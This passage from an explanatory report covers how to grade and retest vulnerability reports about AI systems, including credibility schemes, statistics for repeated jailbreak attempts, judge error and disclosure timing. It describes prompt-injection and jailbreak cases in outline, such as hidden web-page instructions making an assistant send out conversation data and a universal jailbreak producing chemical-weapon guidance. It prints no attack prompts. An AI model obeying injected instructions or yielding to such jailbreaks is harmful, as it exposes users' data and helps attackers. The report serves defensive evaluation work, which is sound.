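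| Effect | Neither exaggerates nor understates it | Exaggerated or unclear, or gives attackers nothing they didn't already have |
| Remedy | Suggests ways to reduce the danger | None listed |
| Presentation | None listed | Rambling, trying to sell something, or misusing technical terms |

Two more signs against a report are that the reporter has sent poor reports before and that the analyst's colleagues don't believe it. CERT/CC also considered counting bad grammar against a report, but decided not to because many reporters write in a second language.

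The analyst weighs these signs but doesn't add them up, because CERT/CC considers them too different in kind to measure on one scale. Three good signs therefore don't cancel three bad ones. The test concerns only whether the vulnerability exists, so a report may be credible even if it exaggerates the harm. For example, a reporter might claim that a flaw in an AI agent could shut down a hospital, when it could only delete the agent's own notes. The exaggeration is still a reason to examine the report more closely, because more extreme claims need better evidence.

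Language models have made many of the favourable signs easy to fake, so an analyst who only reads a report may find nothing wrong. Running the code gives much better evidence than checking that the report includes it. The warning signs are still useful, particularly the one about pictures. People often report chatbot flaws with screenshots of a conversation, which are easy to fake and seldom contain everything a tester needs.

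CERT/CC advises suspicion when a reporter claims to have found a disastrous flaw in an established product with little effort, because earlier researchers have usually found the easy ones. It makes an exception for flaws found with a completely new method. AI tools can be such a method, so analysts can no longer dismiss these claims as readily.

Presuming that reports are credible also creates more work than it used to. CERT/CC justifies the presumption by saying that a coordinator will "occasionally" do extra work on a bad report, but at the rate curl's bounty programme saw in 2025, an analyst would work through more than 19 bad reports for each good one. A coordinator facing that rate could keep the presumption but require a working demonstration first, as GitHub now does for AI-assisted findings.

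CVE records rarely include an SSVC analysis, because CNAs don't commonly supply one. In its pilot for AI companies, the CVE Program recommends that participants have a language model attempt the analysis. This could help users decide what to fix first, but it wouldn't count as independent confirmation if the same company's model also found the flaw.

### The Admiralty code

The Admiralty code, which comes from military intelligence, gives a report two separate ratings. A letter shows how reliable the source is, and a number shows how credible the information is.

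| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

An analyst who gets a probably true claim from a usually reliable source grades it B2. F and 6, the last grades on each scale, mean that the analyst doesn't know how reliable the source is or whether the claim is true. A first-time reporter therefore starts at F, while E is for someone with a bad record. Security teams also use the code when they exchange information about attacks. MISP, an open-source platform for sharing such information, offers the code as tags that users can attach to an entry.

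The code grades a source separately from its claim, but analysts can apply it honestly and still disagree. With Stuart Beck's claim about SGLang, one analyst might treat Beck as the source and choose F because they know nothing about his earlier work. Another might treat CERT/CC as the source because it published the advisory, and choose A. They could also disagree about the number. An analyst who assumes that Wiz tested the flaw would count its list of affected versions as a second source, while one who suspects that Wiz only read the record would not. The same claim could therefore be F2 or A1. Analysts could avoid much of this disagreement by agreeing that the source is whoever observed the flaw, and that a second source counts only if it ran its own test.

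### OSVDB's label for false claims

The Open Source Vulnerability Database (OSVDB), which closed in April 2016, could keep false claims on record without endorsing them. *The Five High-level Types of Vulnerability Reports* (Jericho, 2014) describes how its staff could flag an entry as "not-a-vuln" or "myth/fake", in addition to giving it a CVSS score. Jericho, the pen name of Brian Martin, one of the project's leaders, wrote that the staff usually had time only to review the information the reporter had disclosed. An entry without a flag might therefore also have been false.

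*Article suggestion*, a 2006 message forwarded to a mailing list about vulnerability databases, describes a case in which OSVDB marked a claimed flaw as "Myth/Fake" after new analysis. It criticizes beginners who tested software only by pasting certain characters into a form and drawing conclusions from the output, and claims that false alerts commonly reached several databases. The message defends software developers against such reports and gives no figures, so it is weak evidence of how common they were. It does show that people were complaining about false entries spreading between databases long before language models could write them.

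A label like this is useful because copies of a false claim often outlast the original. If OSVDB had deleted the entry, someone who later found the claim in another database could not have learned that anyone had examined it. A rejected CVE record partly serves the same purpose, but a CNA may reject a record for clerical reasons, whereas "myth/fake" means the claim itself was judged false.

Other databases have continued the practice. Jericho (2018) describes in *Case Study* how the company Risk Based Security flagged entries as "not a vulnerability" when a researcher had misunderstood a program or overlooked something that already prevented the attack. VulDB flags false positives but keeps them accessible, and it never overwrites or deletes the history of its corrections.

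Such a label is harder to apply to a report about an AI model, because an outsider can't show that a hosted chatbot never gave a particular answer. An AI registry that used "fake" for every claim it failed to reproduce would probably mislabel some real flaws. It should reserve the word for cases with positive evidence of fabrication, such as a transcript dated before the model's release.

### Three invented reports, graded

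Three made-up reports show how the schemes differ in practice.

The first concerns an open-source framework for building AI agents. A first-time reporter claims that a malicious document can make an agent run commands on the user's machine, and publishes code that does it. An analyst at another organisation runs the code and gets the same result. The supplier hasn't replied.

In the second case, a researcher sees a hosted assistant obey instructions hidden in a web page and send part of the user's conversation to an outside address. This is a prompt injection. Suppliers have confirmed most of the researcher's earlier reports. The researcher saves the page and a log of the session but can't reproduce the attack.

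The third report comes from a new, anonymous account. It claims that outsiders can take full control of the servers behind a popular chatbot, but gives no steps to reproduce the attack, affected version or proof of concept.

| Scheme | Agent framework | Hosted assistant | Anonymous claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 2 | Confirmed (1.00) | Unconfirmed (0.90) | Unconfirmed (0.90) |
| CVSS 3.1 | Confirmed (1.00) | Unknown (0.92) | Unknown (0.92) |
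| CVSS 4.0 | No grade | No grade | No grade |
| SSVC | Credible | Probably credible | Not credible |
| Admiralty code | F1 | B3 | F6 |
| OSVDB's labels | No flag | No flag | No flag unless someone disproves it |

The schemes that offer a grade agree about the agent framework because the independent test satisfies them all. The supplier's silence doesn't weaken the report, and neither does the F in the Admiralty grade, since the reporter's record hardly matters once somebody else has repeated the attack.

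The three schemes disagree most about the report on the hosted assistant. Under CVSS 3.1 it probably gets the lowest level, because FIRST's own example of "Unknown" is an intermittent crash that nobody can reproduce. Under SSVC, the named product, the attack scenario and the saved page make the report more credible. An analyst might think the failed repeats make it less credible, but the presumption of credibility should usually decide a close case. The Admiralty grade of B3 falls between the two because the source is good but the evidence is thin. Failed repeats are weaker evidence against a report about a language model than against one about ordinary software.

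CVSS also fails to distinguish the hosted assistant report from the anonymous claim. If both had a base score of 9.8, version 3.1 would lower both to 9.1, even though the hosted assistant report includes a log from an experienced researcher and the anonymous claim includes nothing to check. "Unknown" is arguably too high for the anonymous claim, since FIRST defines it for cases with reports of actual effects, but there is no lower level. SSVC clearly separates the two reports, and a coordinator could decline the anonymous claim and ask for more details.

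The anonymous claim should still be graded F6 rather than E5, because the analyst has no way to test it, no evidence that the account is dishonest and no particular reason to think the claim improbable. OSVDB's "myth/fake" label would be wrong for the same reason. If the account later posts steps that work, the analyst can change the grade straight from F6 to F1 without having to withdraw an accusation.

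### Do grades give false precision?

The first objection to such grades is that they make a guess look like a measurement. This objection is strongest against the CVSS multipliers. FIRST's committee fitted the 3.1 formula to expert judgements of real vulnerabilities, and it accepted scores up to 0.5 outside the range for the severity level the experts had chosen. Lowering Report Confidence by one level takes only 0.3 or 0.4 off a score of 9.8, which is less than the error the committee accepted.

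A grade in words or letters avoids the false precision of a decimal score, but it can still look more exact than it is, because two analysts may both choose "possibly true" and mean quite different odds. CERT/CC's yes-or-no answer implies the least precision, but it puts an independently reproduced flaw in the same category as a well-written report that nobody has tested.

The objection is a good reason not to multiply a severity score by confidence, but a weak reason to omit the confidence grade. Readers who see only "9.8, critical" will assume some level of confidence, often too much. It is better to publish the reason with the grade, for example "Reasonable: one outside tester reproduced the effect on 3 March, cause unknown", so that readers who disagree with the grade can judge from the facts.

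### Do they favour known researchers?

The Admiralty code favours known researchers, because half of every grade depends on the source. If an unknown student had filed the report about the hosted assistant, with the same page and log, it would have been graded F3 instead of B3. A busy company would probably have looked at the B3 report first.

Some preference for known reporters is justified. Logs are easy to fake, so when nobody can repeat an attack, the reporter's past accuracy is evidence. It should matter less as better evidence arrives, and the code allows this, since a newcomer's reproduced flaw is F1. The preference does harm when a team treats F as a bad mark, or when reports from unknown people wait so long that nobody tests them.

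CERT/CC's list gives famous researchers no formal advantage over newcomers, because it counts a record of poor reports against a reporter but doesn't count a good reputation in their favour. Reputation can still have an effect through colleagues' opinions, since colleagues may doubt a report only because they have never heard of its author. The penalty for past reports also works only on people who keep using the same name, and someone who sends fabricated reports can open a new account, as whoever wrote the SQLite advisories may have done.

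### Can a supplier veto a finding?

In principle, all three schemes allow a finding to be confirmed without the supplier's agreement. CVSS 2 accepts a working public exploit as confirmation, CVSS 3.1 accepts detailed reports that others can check against the source code, and CERT/CC accepts an independent analyst's result. The invented report about the agent framework gets the top grade under all three, even though the supplier hasn't responded.

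The supplier of a hosted model has more influence over the grade. If ten outside teams make the same assistant leak data, their finding can be graded "Reasonable" under CVSS 3.1 without the supplier's help, but "Confirmed" requires either available source code or the supplier's confirmation. Only the supplier has the code, so if it stays silent, the grade stays at "Reasonable". This lowers a base score of 9.8 only to 9.5. SSVC doesn't limit independent confirmation in this way, so CERT/CC's rule suits closed AI systems better.

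Suppliers also benefit when the evidence is weak. In its published notes, CERT/CC accepts a supplier's statement that it is "Not Affected" unless there is strong evidence to the contrary, and marks a supplier as "Affected" only on strong evidence, such as first-hand knowledge or the supplier's own acknowledgement. An AI company that denied the hosted assistant's one-time leak would therefore probably be listed as "Not Affected". Accepting a denial by default is sensible for ordinary software, because the supplier knows which products contain the faulty code. It is less safe for model behaviour, because the supplier may have run the prompt only a few times without reproducing the problem.

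CERT/CC partly makes up for this by publishing the supplier's full statement alongside its own findings and accepting that the two may disagree. VulDB goes further and keeps an entry available even if the supplier or the researcher withdraws the original analysis. Both practices let a supplier object without erasing the finding. A registry can do the same by recording the supplier's answer in a separate field, so that a denial doesn't automatically lower the confidence grade.

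### Do AI registries publish confidence grades?

None of the AI registries described earlier is known to give its entries a formal confidence grade. AVID's four report types come closest, but they don't rate confidence. VulDB, which covers all kinds of software, has the clearest example of a published grade.

The AI vulnerability database that Fazelnia and colleagues propose wouldn't fill the gap either. Its record format has 15 fields, including severity, exploitability and status, but none for confidence. The example statuses are "unresolved" and "patched", which both imply that the flaw exists. The sample record describes an attack that reveals whether a particular person's data was used to train a model. It lists Google and Amazon cloud services as affected and rates the flaw 9.0, or "critical", but the format has no field for whether either company or an outside tester had confirmed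 it.

Fazelnia and colleagues argue that severity scores for AI need regular reassessment, because a system's behaviour can change as it learns from new data. Confidence grades need reassessment too, because a supplier may replace a hosted model after a tester has confirmed a flaw in it. A confidence grade for a hosted model should therefore include a date and, where the supplier discloses it, the model version.

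## How is a report tested when a model's output varies?

A tester who repeats a request many times can estimate how often it produces the reported behavior, within a margin of error. If a chatbot misbehaves in 3 of 20 attempts, the observed rate is 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 36%. Many reports offer much less evidence, often a single transcript.

### What a single transcript proves

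A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. At temperature zero, the model should always pick the most likely word. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much this randomness affects refusals by sending 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, at four temperatures. Another language model labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests. Even at temperature zero, it changed for about 5% to 12%, which Larsen attributes to tiny rounding differences in the hardware and to inconsistent labelling.

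For one of the models, a single reply still matched the most common label 92.5% of the time. But the requests people report as flaws are probably less stable than average, because nobody would report a request that a model always refused.

A transcript can also leave out conditions that affected the reply. The company running a chatbot usually gives the model standing instructions that users can't see, and the same model may answer differently without them. Earlier messages also affect the reply. Someone could ask a bank's chatbot to write a scene in which a careless clerk reads out an account number, then crop the screenshot so that only the number remains. The supplier may also have changed the model since the conversation. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated safety tests, left out proprietary models partly because suppliers often update or withdraw them without notice.

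Anyone can also fake a screenshot by editing the web page's text in their browser. The supplier may be able to detect this by checking its own record of the conversation.

If a transcript is authentic and complete, it proves that the system gave that reply at least once under those conditions. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call such evidence an "existence proof" in *Comparison requires valid measurement* and distinguish it from a measurement of how often something happens. A pharmacy chatbot revealing a patient's prescription to a stranger is a serious problem even if it happens only once. But language models can invent plausible prescriptions, so someone still has to compare the reply with the pharmacy's records.

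A single success is weak evidence of how often an attack works unless the reporter also discloses the failures. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the example of an attack that works 1% of the time and has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 attempts. A reporter who tried 90 times and published only the one success would have the same transcript as a reporter who succeeded on the first attempt.

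### A repeat test, step by step

Suppose a report claims that a certain prompt makes a shop's chatbot reveal another customer's address. A tester could check it as follows:

1. Record the model version, route of access and settings, and keep them the same throughout.
2. Define success before seeing any replies. The tester could open two accounts, enter an invented address in the first and ask for it from the second. A reply would count as a success only if it contained that address.
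3. Choose the number of attempts in advance, start a new conversation for each one and save every reply in full. A tester who stopped at the first success, on the third attempt, would report a rate of 33% even if the true rate was far lower.
4. Make the same number of attempts with a plain request for the address, without the wording that supposedly triggers the flaw.
5. Judge every reply by the definition from step 2.
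6. Report the number of successes, the number of attempts and the margin of error.

Keeping the version the same is difficult with a hosted product. Longpre and colleagues note that "Claude" covers several model families, versions and modes, which people can use through Anthropic's website, its programming interface or other products such as Cursor. A tester who uses the programming interface to check a claim about the website may be testing a system with different standing instructions.

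A program can search the chatbot's replies for the planted address, but success is harder to define for a jailbreak. A reply that isn't a refusal can still be useless to an attacker, and some supposedly forbidden requests are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests about politics that an earlier study had treated as violations of suppliers' rules. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed.

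The plain request in step 4 is necessary because repeating a request can produce an apparent success without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the 160 plain requests from the same study 50 times to Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model, at a very high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The original study had reported 31% for one attempt per request and 88% for its best jailbreak, which had about 50 attempts. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different judges, but most of that jailbreak's apparent advantage may have come from the extra attempts.

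### How many attempts are enough?

Testers can express the uncertainty in a rate as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. The textbook method works badly for small tests. For 3 successes in 20 attempts, it gives a range from −1% to 31%, and a negative rate is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. With an observed rate p, n attempts and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the formula is:

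Wilson interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.15 and n = 20, the interval runs from 5.2% to 36.0%, with its midpoint at 20.6%.

If no attempt succeeds, the number of attempts still gives an upper bound on the true rate. A behaviour with a true rate r does not appear in any of 20 attempts with probability (1 − r)^20. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives r = 13.9%, the one-sided 95% upper bound. A company that sends a reported prompt 20 times and gets 20 refusals could therefore still have a model that fails about one time in seven. The table uses this bound where there were no successes and the Wilson interval elsewhere.

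| Successes | Attempts | Observed rate | Plausible true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0% | Up to 14% |
| 0 | 100 | 0% | Up to 3% |
| 0 | 300 | 0% | Up to 1% |
| 3 | 20 | 15% | 5% to 36% |
| 15 | 100 | 15% | 9% to 23% |
| 150 | 1,000 | 15% | 13% to 17% |

Larsen recommends as few as three attempts at low temperatures to find a model's usual response. But a flaw report often concerns an unusual response, which takes many more attempts to detect. A behaviour that occurs in 1% of responses has an 82% chance of not appearing in 20 attempts.

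These ranges account only for random variation between attempts. They are valid only if the attempts are independent, the rate stays the same throughout the test and every reply is labeled correctly. They apply only to the prompt and settings the tester used.

### When the judge is wrong

People can read 20 replies, but larger tests usually rely on an automated judge, which is often another language model. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies as successes. In 100 harmless replies, it will flag about five. In 20, it has about a 7.5% chance of flagging three or more, so a result of 3 in 20 could be entirely due to the judge's errors. The problem is worse if the tester counts an attack as successful when any reply is flagged, because the chance of at least one false success in 100 harmless replies is over 99%. If the judge flags only a few replies, a person should read them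 all.

Real judges can be worse than this. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio language models safer, compares a judge's labels with human labels for 500 replies. The judge wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 harmless replies (13.7%) and missed 3 of the 186 harmful ones (1.6%). All 43 wrongly flagged replies began with a clear refusal and then discussed the topic harmlessly, for example by explaining why the request was dangerous.

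If a tester knows a judge's error rates, they can correct the result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this formula:

Corrected rate = (observed rate − false alarm rate) / (1 − false alarm rate − miss rate)

If the judge in *SARSteer* flagged 20 of 100 replies, the corrected rate would be (0.200 − 0.137) / (1 − 0.137 − 0.016), or about 7%. The raw rate would be nearly three times that. False alarms inflate the measured rate most when real successes are rare, because there are more harmless replies to mislabel. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a judge with a 30% false alarm rate and a 10% miss rate overstates any true rate below 75%.

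The correction depends on a sample of replies that people have labelled, and its margin of error must include that sample's uncertainty. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends stating the sample size and whether the result is raw or corrected. It also warns against using one sample for several models without justification. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical judge that is 80% accurate on two systems that each fail half the time. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, it estimates a failure rate of 60% for one and 46% for the other.

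*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives the most pessimistic results. The researchers ran several attacks on four open models and kept only the replies that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of these replies, counting a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave wouldn't work. By the paper's counts, 1,437 replies were harmful and 5,205, or 78%, were harmless. The paper gives 78% as the harmful share, so it appears to have swapped the percentages.

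The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. On average, the judges were right only slightly more often than a coin flip would be. They sometimes agreed almost unanimously on a wrong answer, so a second automated judge is a poor substitute for a person. The sample excluded replies that the first judge had rated safe, which would have included most plain refusals. The near-chance accuracy therefore applies to doubtful cases, not to everything a judge would grade in an ordinary test.

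### Published success rates on retesting

Researchers have often measured lower success rates when they retested published jailbreaks. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes one that supposedly worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. The original paper's example reply broke off partway. When Souly and colleagues repeated the attack, the replies were mostly empty or incoherent, and the complete versions contained no usable instructions.

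Souly and colleagues built StrongREJECT, a set of 313 forbidden requests with a method for scoring the replies. A language model classifies each reply as a refusal or not and rates how specific and convincing it is. Refusals score 0, and other replies get the average of the two ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. They tested 37 jailbreak methods on three models and found that most scored substantially lower than the original papers had claimed. The best single method averaged 0.74 against GPT-4o, and most averaged below 0.3.

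Part of the drop comes from stricter scoring, since many other studies would count a half-useful reply as a full success. But the stricter scores were also closer to human opinion. Souly and colleagues had five people rate each of 1,361 replies. Compared with those ratings, StrongREJECT's scores were about 0.01 too high on average, while a simple search for refusal phrases was 0.48 too high. An attacker who used the best method for each request would still have averaged at least 0.95 on all three models, so the lower scores didn't mean that the models were safe.

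Nguyen and colleagues found a similar gap in 2026. They tested eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 requests. One family of attacks succeeded 96.0% of the time when any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but only 2.7% of the time when a language model graded the replies by StrongREJECT's criteria. For one of the three models tested, they read the 50 replies that a scoring program had ranked highest and found that 31 only restated the request.

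They also sent the 50 plain requests to Llama 2 100 times each, with no jailbreak, and counted a request as a success if at least one reply passed. The result depended heavily on the judge:

| How Nguyen and colleagues judged the replies | Requests with a success |
|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Language model with StrongREJECT's criteria | 50% |
| Informal reading by a person | About 42% |

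With only one attempt per request, the language model judge had found no successes. A strict judge can therefore greatly reduce a published success rate, and extra attempts can greatly increase it. Nguyen and colleagues didn't repeat the whole experiment or validate the judge independently, and don't claim the differences are statistically significant. Their results may not apply to larger commercial models.

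Published comparisons often give one method more attempts than another. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study in which one jailbreak scored 89% with 392 attempts per request and another scored 31% with one. With 392 attempts, even a method that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

A lower success rate on retesting can also result from the tester's own errors. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes an attempt to rebuild published attacks as working code. For the six attacks with the largest shortfalls, the first rebuilt versions had success rates averaging 16.2 percentage points below the originals. Refining the code reduced that gap to 7.6 points. A tester who stopped at the first version would have blamed the original papers for errors in the new code.

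### How to record a failed reproduction

A registry should use "not reproduced" to describe a test result, not to judge the claim. A useful entry would read: "Not reproduced in 100 attempts through the website on 9 March, five days after the report. The true rate on that date was probably below 3%. The supplier has not said whether the model changed." If an entry says only "not reproduced", readers can't tell how many attempts were made or how careful they were.

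What the result implies for the original claim depends on the model version:

- If the tester used the same version and settings, 100 failures are good evidence against a claim that the behaviour is common. They are weak evidence against a claim that it happens once in 500 attempts.
- If the supplier has changed the model, the result applies only to the new version. The original claim stays unconfirmed, because nobody has tested the version it concerned.
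- If nobody outside the company knows whether the model changed, the entry should record the version as unknown. The registry shouldn't mark the flaw as either false or fixed.

A difference between two small tests doesn't show that the supplier changed anything. A reporter might record 3 successes in 20 attempts, and a later tester none in 20. Even if the success rate stayed the same, all three successes would fall in the first batch about 12% of the time. With 15 successes in the first 100 attempts and none in the next 100, that chance would be less than one in 30,000. Something almost certainly changed in that case, but it could have been the model, its standing instructions, a filter or the way the tester ran the attempts.

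If the supplier still has the old version, it may be able to settle the question by running the test on that version. The registry should record the result separately from any outside test results and include the number of attempts.

### The minimum evidence to record

A later reader could not repeat the test from most existing records. Bieringer and colleagues surveyed nine collections of AI incidents and vulnerabilities and found reproducible entries in only three. Automated tests are an exception, since anyone can rerun the scans that AVID has imported. To check other behavioural reports, a reader would need at least the details below. The list combines what developers told Longpre and colleagues they needed with recommendations by Nguyen and colleagues on reporting jailbreak tests. It adds the details needed to interpret a failed reproduction.

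| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| System | Supplier, product, model version and mode, with "unknown" where necessary |
| Access | Website, programming interface or another company's product, and the user's location |
| Date | When each set of attempts took place, including the time zone |
| Input | The exact prompt, all earlier messages and any attached files |
| Settings | Temperature, standing instructions, tools and memory, as far as the tester knows them |
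| Success | The definition, and whether the tester wrote it before seeing the replies |
| Attempts | The number of successes and failures, and the rule for when to stop |
| Comparison | The result of making the plain request the same number of times |
| Judging | Who or what judged the replies, and how many labels a person checked |
| Output | Every complete reply, or where a later tester can ask to see them |
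| Result | The rate, its margin of error and any correction for judge error |

A user who finds a flaw by chance won't be able to fill in all of these fields. The registry should still accept the report and mark the missing fields as unknown, so that a tester can see what to establish first. The number of failed attempts is especially likely to go unrecorded, because people seldom think of failures as evidence. Even a rough figure, such as "about 30 tries", would help a tester decide whether 20 attempts are enough.

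## When may an unconfirmed report be made public?

A reporter may normally publish an unconfirmed claim after telling the supplier and giving it a fair chance to respond. Security professionals call this coordinated disclosure, and the usual wait is 45 or 90 days. The supplier doesn't have to agree that the flaw exists. Deciding how much to publish is harder with AI systems, because a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards may work for anyone who copies it.

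The CVE Program doesn't determine when a report may be made public. Under rule 3.2.6, it neither follows nor requires a particular disclosure policy, although each CNA must publish guidance on how its assignment of CVE IDs fits in with disclosure. A CNA should make a reasonable effort to notify the supplier before assigning a CVE ID to a flaw in someone else's product. But a CNA of last resort with limited resources may skip this step for suppliers that aren't CNAs, so a CVE record doesn't prove that the supplier was warned. Under the current rules, that exception would cover a project like SQLite, whose lead developer complained that MITRE never got in touch.

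### The usual deadlines

The best-known timetables come from CERT/CC and from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. The table draws on CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, its advice in *Disclosure Timing*, and Project Zero's policy (Google Project Zero, 2019), last updated in July 2025.

| Situation | CERT/CC | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 45 days after the first report, with or without a fix | 90 days |
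| The supplier releases a fix in time | Negotiates the date if necessary | Publishes details 30 days after the fix |
| The fix needs longer | May wait, especially if a standard or the core of an operating system has to change | Allows up to 14 more days if the supplier commits to a fix |
| Attackers are already using the flaw | Will probably publish sooner | Allows 7 days |
| The supplier doesn't reply | Considers this a reason to publish early | Publishes at the deadline |
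| The supplier denies the flaw | Considers this a reason to publish early, and posts the supplier's statement | Publishes the details with its own assessment of the denial |

Suppliers usually meet Project Zero's deadline. By 29 July 2025, the team had counted 2,131 flaws under the 90-day rule and had published only 95 of them without a fix. It introduced deadlines because, when it let suppliers set the date, many fixes took more than six months and some never came. Suppliers can therefore work to a deadline. But few companies would ignore a report from Google, and Project Zero understands that some suppliers put its reports ahead of those without a deadline, so a student who reports a chatbot flaw shouldn't expect the same treatment.

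AI-written reports about ordinary software have made these timetables harder to meet. Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, describes projects with a 90-day limit whose processes are "bursting at the seams". In the same mailing-list discussion, Bachmeyer (2026) argues that maintainers should refuse to keep AI-found flaws secret at all. Several groups using language models had reported the same flaw while the first report was still confidential, so an attacker with a similar model could have found it too. This is a good argument against long secrecy for flaws that common tools can find. It is weaker for flaws that take unusual skill or access to discover, and maintainers often can't tell which kind a report describes.

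### When the supplier is silent or denies the flaw

A supplier can't delay disclosure by ignoring the report, because CERT/CC typically starts its 45-day countdown to disclosure at the first attempt to make contact. If the supplier doesn't answer, CERT/CC tries to alert companies that build the product into their own, according to its *An Overview of the Coordination Process*.

A denial can bring publication forward. If a supplier tells Project Zero that a bug is invalid or won't be fixed, the team publishes the technical details with the status "WontFix". It reasons that there is no need to keep a bug secret if it isn't a security problem. The team says this has led suppliers to assess its reports more carefully.

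The reasoning works less well for AI, because companies often turn down jailbreak reports as out of scope without claiming that the attack fails or is harmless. Someone who followed Project Zero's rule exactly could publish a working method for getting nerve-agent instructions because a security team had called it a "content issue". After the refusal, the reporter no longer has to follow the company's timetable, but the prompt is still as dangerous.

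A similar problem arises when a company doesn't respond to a report. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes a report that Barton-Cooper emailed to xAI, now SpaceXAI, in October 2025. It concerned a universal jailbreak, one that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, and included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. CERT/CC's advice supports both publishing and holding back in this case, because it treats silence as a reason to publish early and severe impact as a reason to hold back. Ten months after the report, Barton-Cooper and Gleave made the company's silence public but left out the prompts. That seems the right compromise, though outsiders can't check whether the jailbreak worked.

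### Announcing that a report exists

Project Zero has been testing a way to disclose that a report exists before publishing its details. Willis (2025) announced that, within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team would publish the supplier, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but withhold technical details and attack code. The main aim is to help companies that build on someone else's component. For example, a phone maker that knows about a pending report on its graphics driver can ask the chip company for the fix.

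The trial was still running on 3 November 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed 44 open reports that were within their deadlines and six that were overdue. Five of the overdue reports concerned Google's own Android and Pixel products, and the oldest two dated from 17 March. A public list lets readers see such delays even when the supplier and the reporter belong to the same company.

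CERT/CC advises against this kind of notice ("Don't tease") because a skilled person who learns that a feature contains a flaw may be able to find the flaw. Willis replies that everyone already expects complex software to have flaws, so a bare notice gives attackers little. His argument is reasonable for a single notice but less so for a cluster. Of the 44 open reports, 30 concerned Apple's image-handling software, so an attacker can see where a skilled team has recently had success.

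For AI systems, the risk of publishing a notice depends on how specific it is. "We have reported a jailbreak in this chatbot" doesn't help attackers, since people find jailbreaks in most chatbots. But an attacker who reads "We have reported that this assistant's memory feature mixes up accounts" could start testing that feature the same day.

These notices also name a supplier before it has had much time to check the claim. Willis describes them as announcing that the team has discovered a vulnerability, but an outsider can conclude only that the team has sent a report. Project Zero's record makes a false alarm unlikely, but the account that invented flaws in SQLite could have posted notices in the same format.

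### Publishing a hash of a withheld report

A hash lets a reporter prove later what a report contained without revealing any of it now. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. Changing one comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string or to find a second text that matches it. A reporter would use one like this:

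1. Write the full report and add a long random string to the end, so that nobody can identify the text by hashing likely guesses.
2. Compute the hash and publish it somewhere that independently records the date, such as a public mailing list.
3. Keep the exact file unchanged.
4. Publish the file when the wait is over, so that anyone can compute its hash and compare the two.

If the hashes match, the text existed by the time the hash became public and has not changed since. The reporter can then show that they didn't rewrite the claim after seeing the supplier's fix.

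The match doesn't show that the claim is true. Someone could invent a transcript of a chatbot leaking medical records, hash it and reveal it three months later, and the hash would still match. The match also doesn't show whether anyone told the supplier or who found the flaw first, since the reporter may have copied the text from someone else. A dishonest reporter could also publish hashes of a thousand guesses and reveal only the one that turned out to be right. Readers can guard against this only if they can see how many hashes the reporter published and what happened to the rest.

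### Did AI developers use hashes in 2026?

Anthropic now publishes a ledger of flaws that its Claude models found in other people's software, with a hash for each finding. In its post on the model Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that over 99% of the flaws it had found still had no patch, so it couldn't responsibly describe them. Before Anthropic contacts the software's maintainers, a ledger entry shows only the hash and a date. Anthropic adds the severity once it has sent the report, and the project and type of bug once the disclosure period ends.

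According to Anthropic, the ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026. Anthropic promises in *About this dashboard* never to remove a hash, and it marks the findings it withdraws. Readers can therefore count its mistakes, which addresses the objection about a thousand guesses.

Anthropic takes the ledger's "date committed" from its own records and warns that it can be earlier than the day the company computed or first listed the hash. An outsider who wants proof of a date can rely only on the earliest copy of the ledger that someone outside Anthropic saved. The security company VulnCheck found several entries for which a patch seemed to predate Anthropic's report to the maintainers. Others had probably found those flaws independently, so a ledger entry doesn't mean that Anthropic found the flaw first.

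An entry may describe a flaw that no one outside Anthropic has confirmed. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, 3,225 (63%) of them without review by an outside security firm, and it says these unreviewed findings may include false positives. The firms judged 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed to be real. That rate may not apply to the unreviewed findings, because Anthropic gives priority to findings it considers serious.

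No AI developer is known to keep such a ledger for flaws in its own models. A ledger would let a company commit to the text of a jailbreak report on the day it arrived and later show how long the fix took. It would also record every reported flaw the company had not fixed, which may be one reason none exists.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google allow

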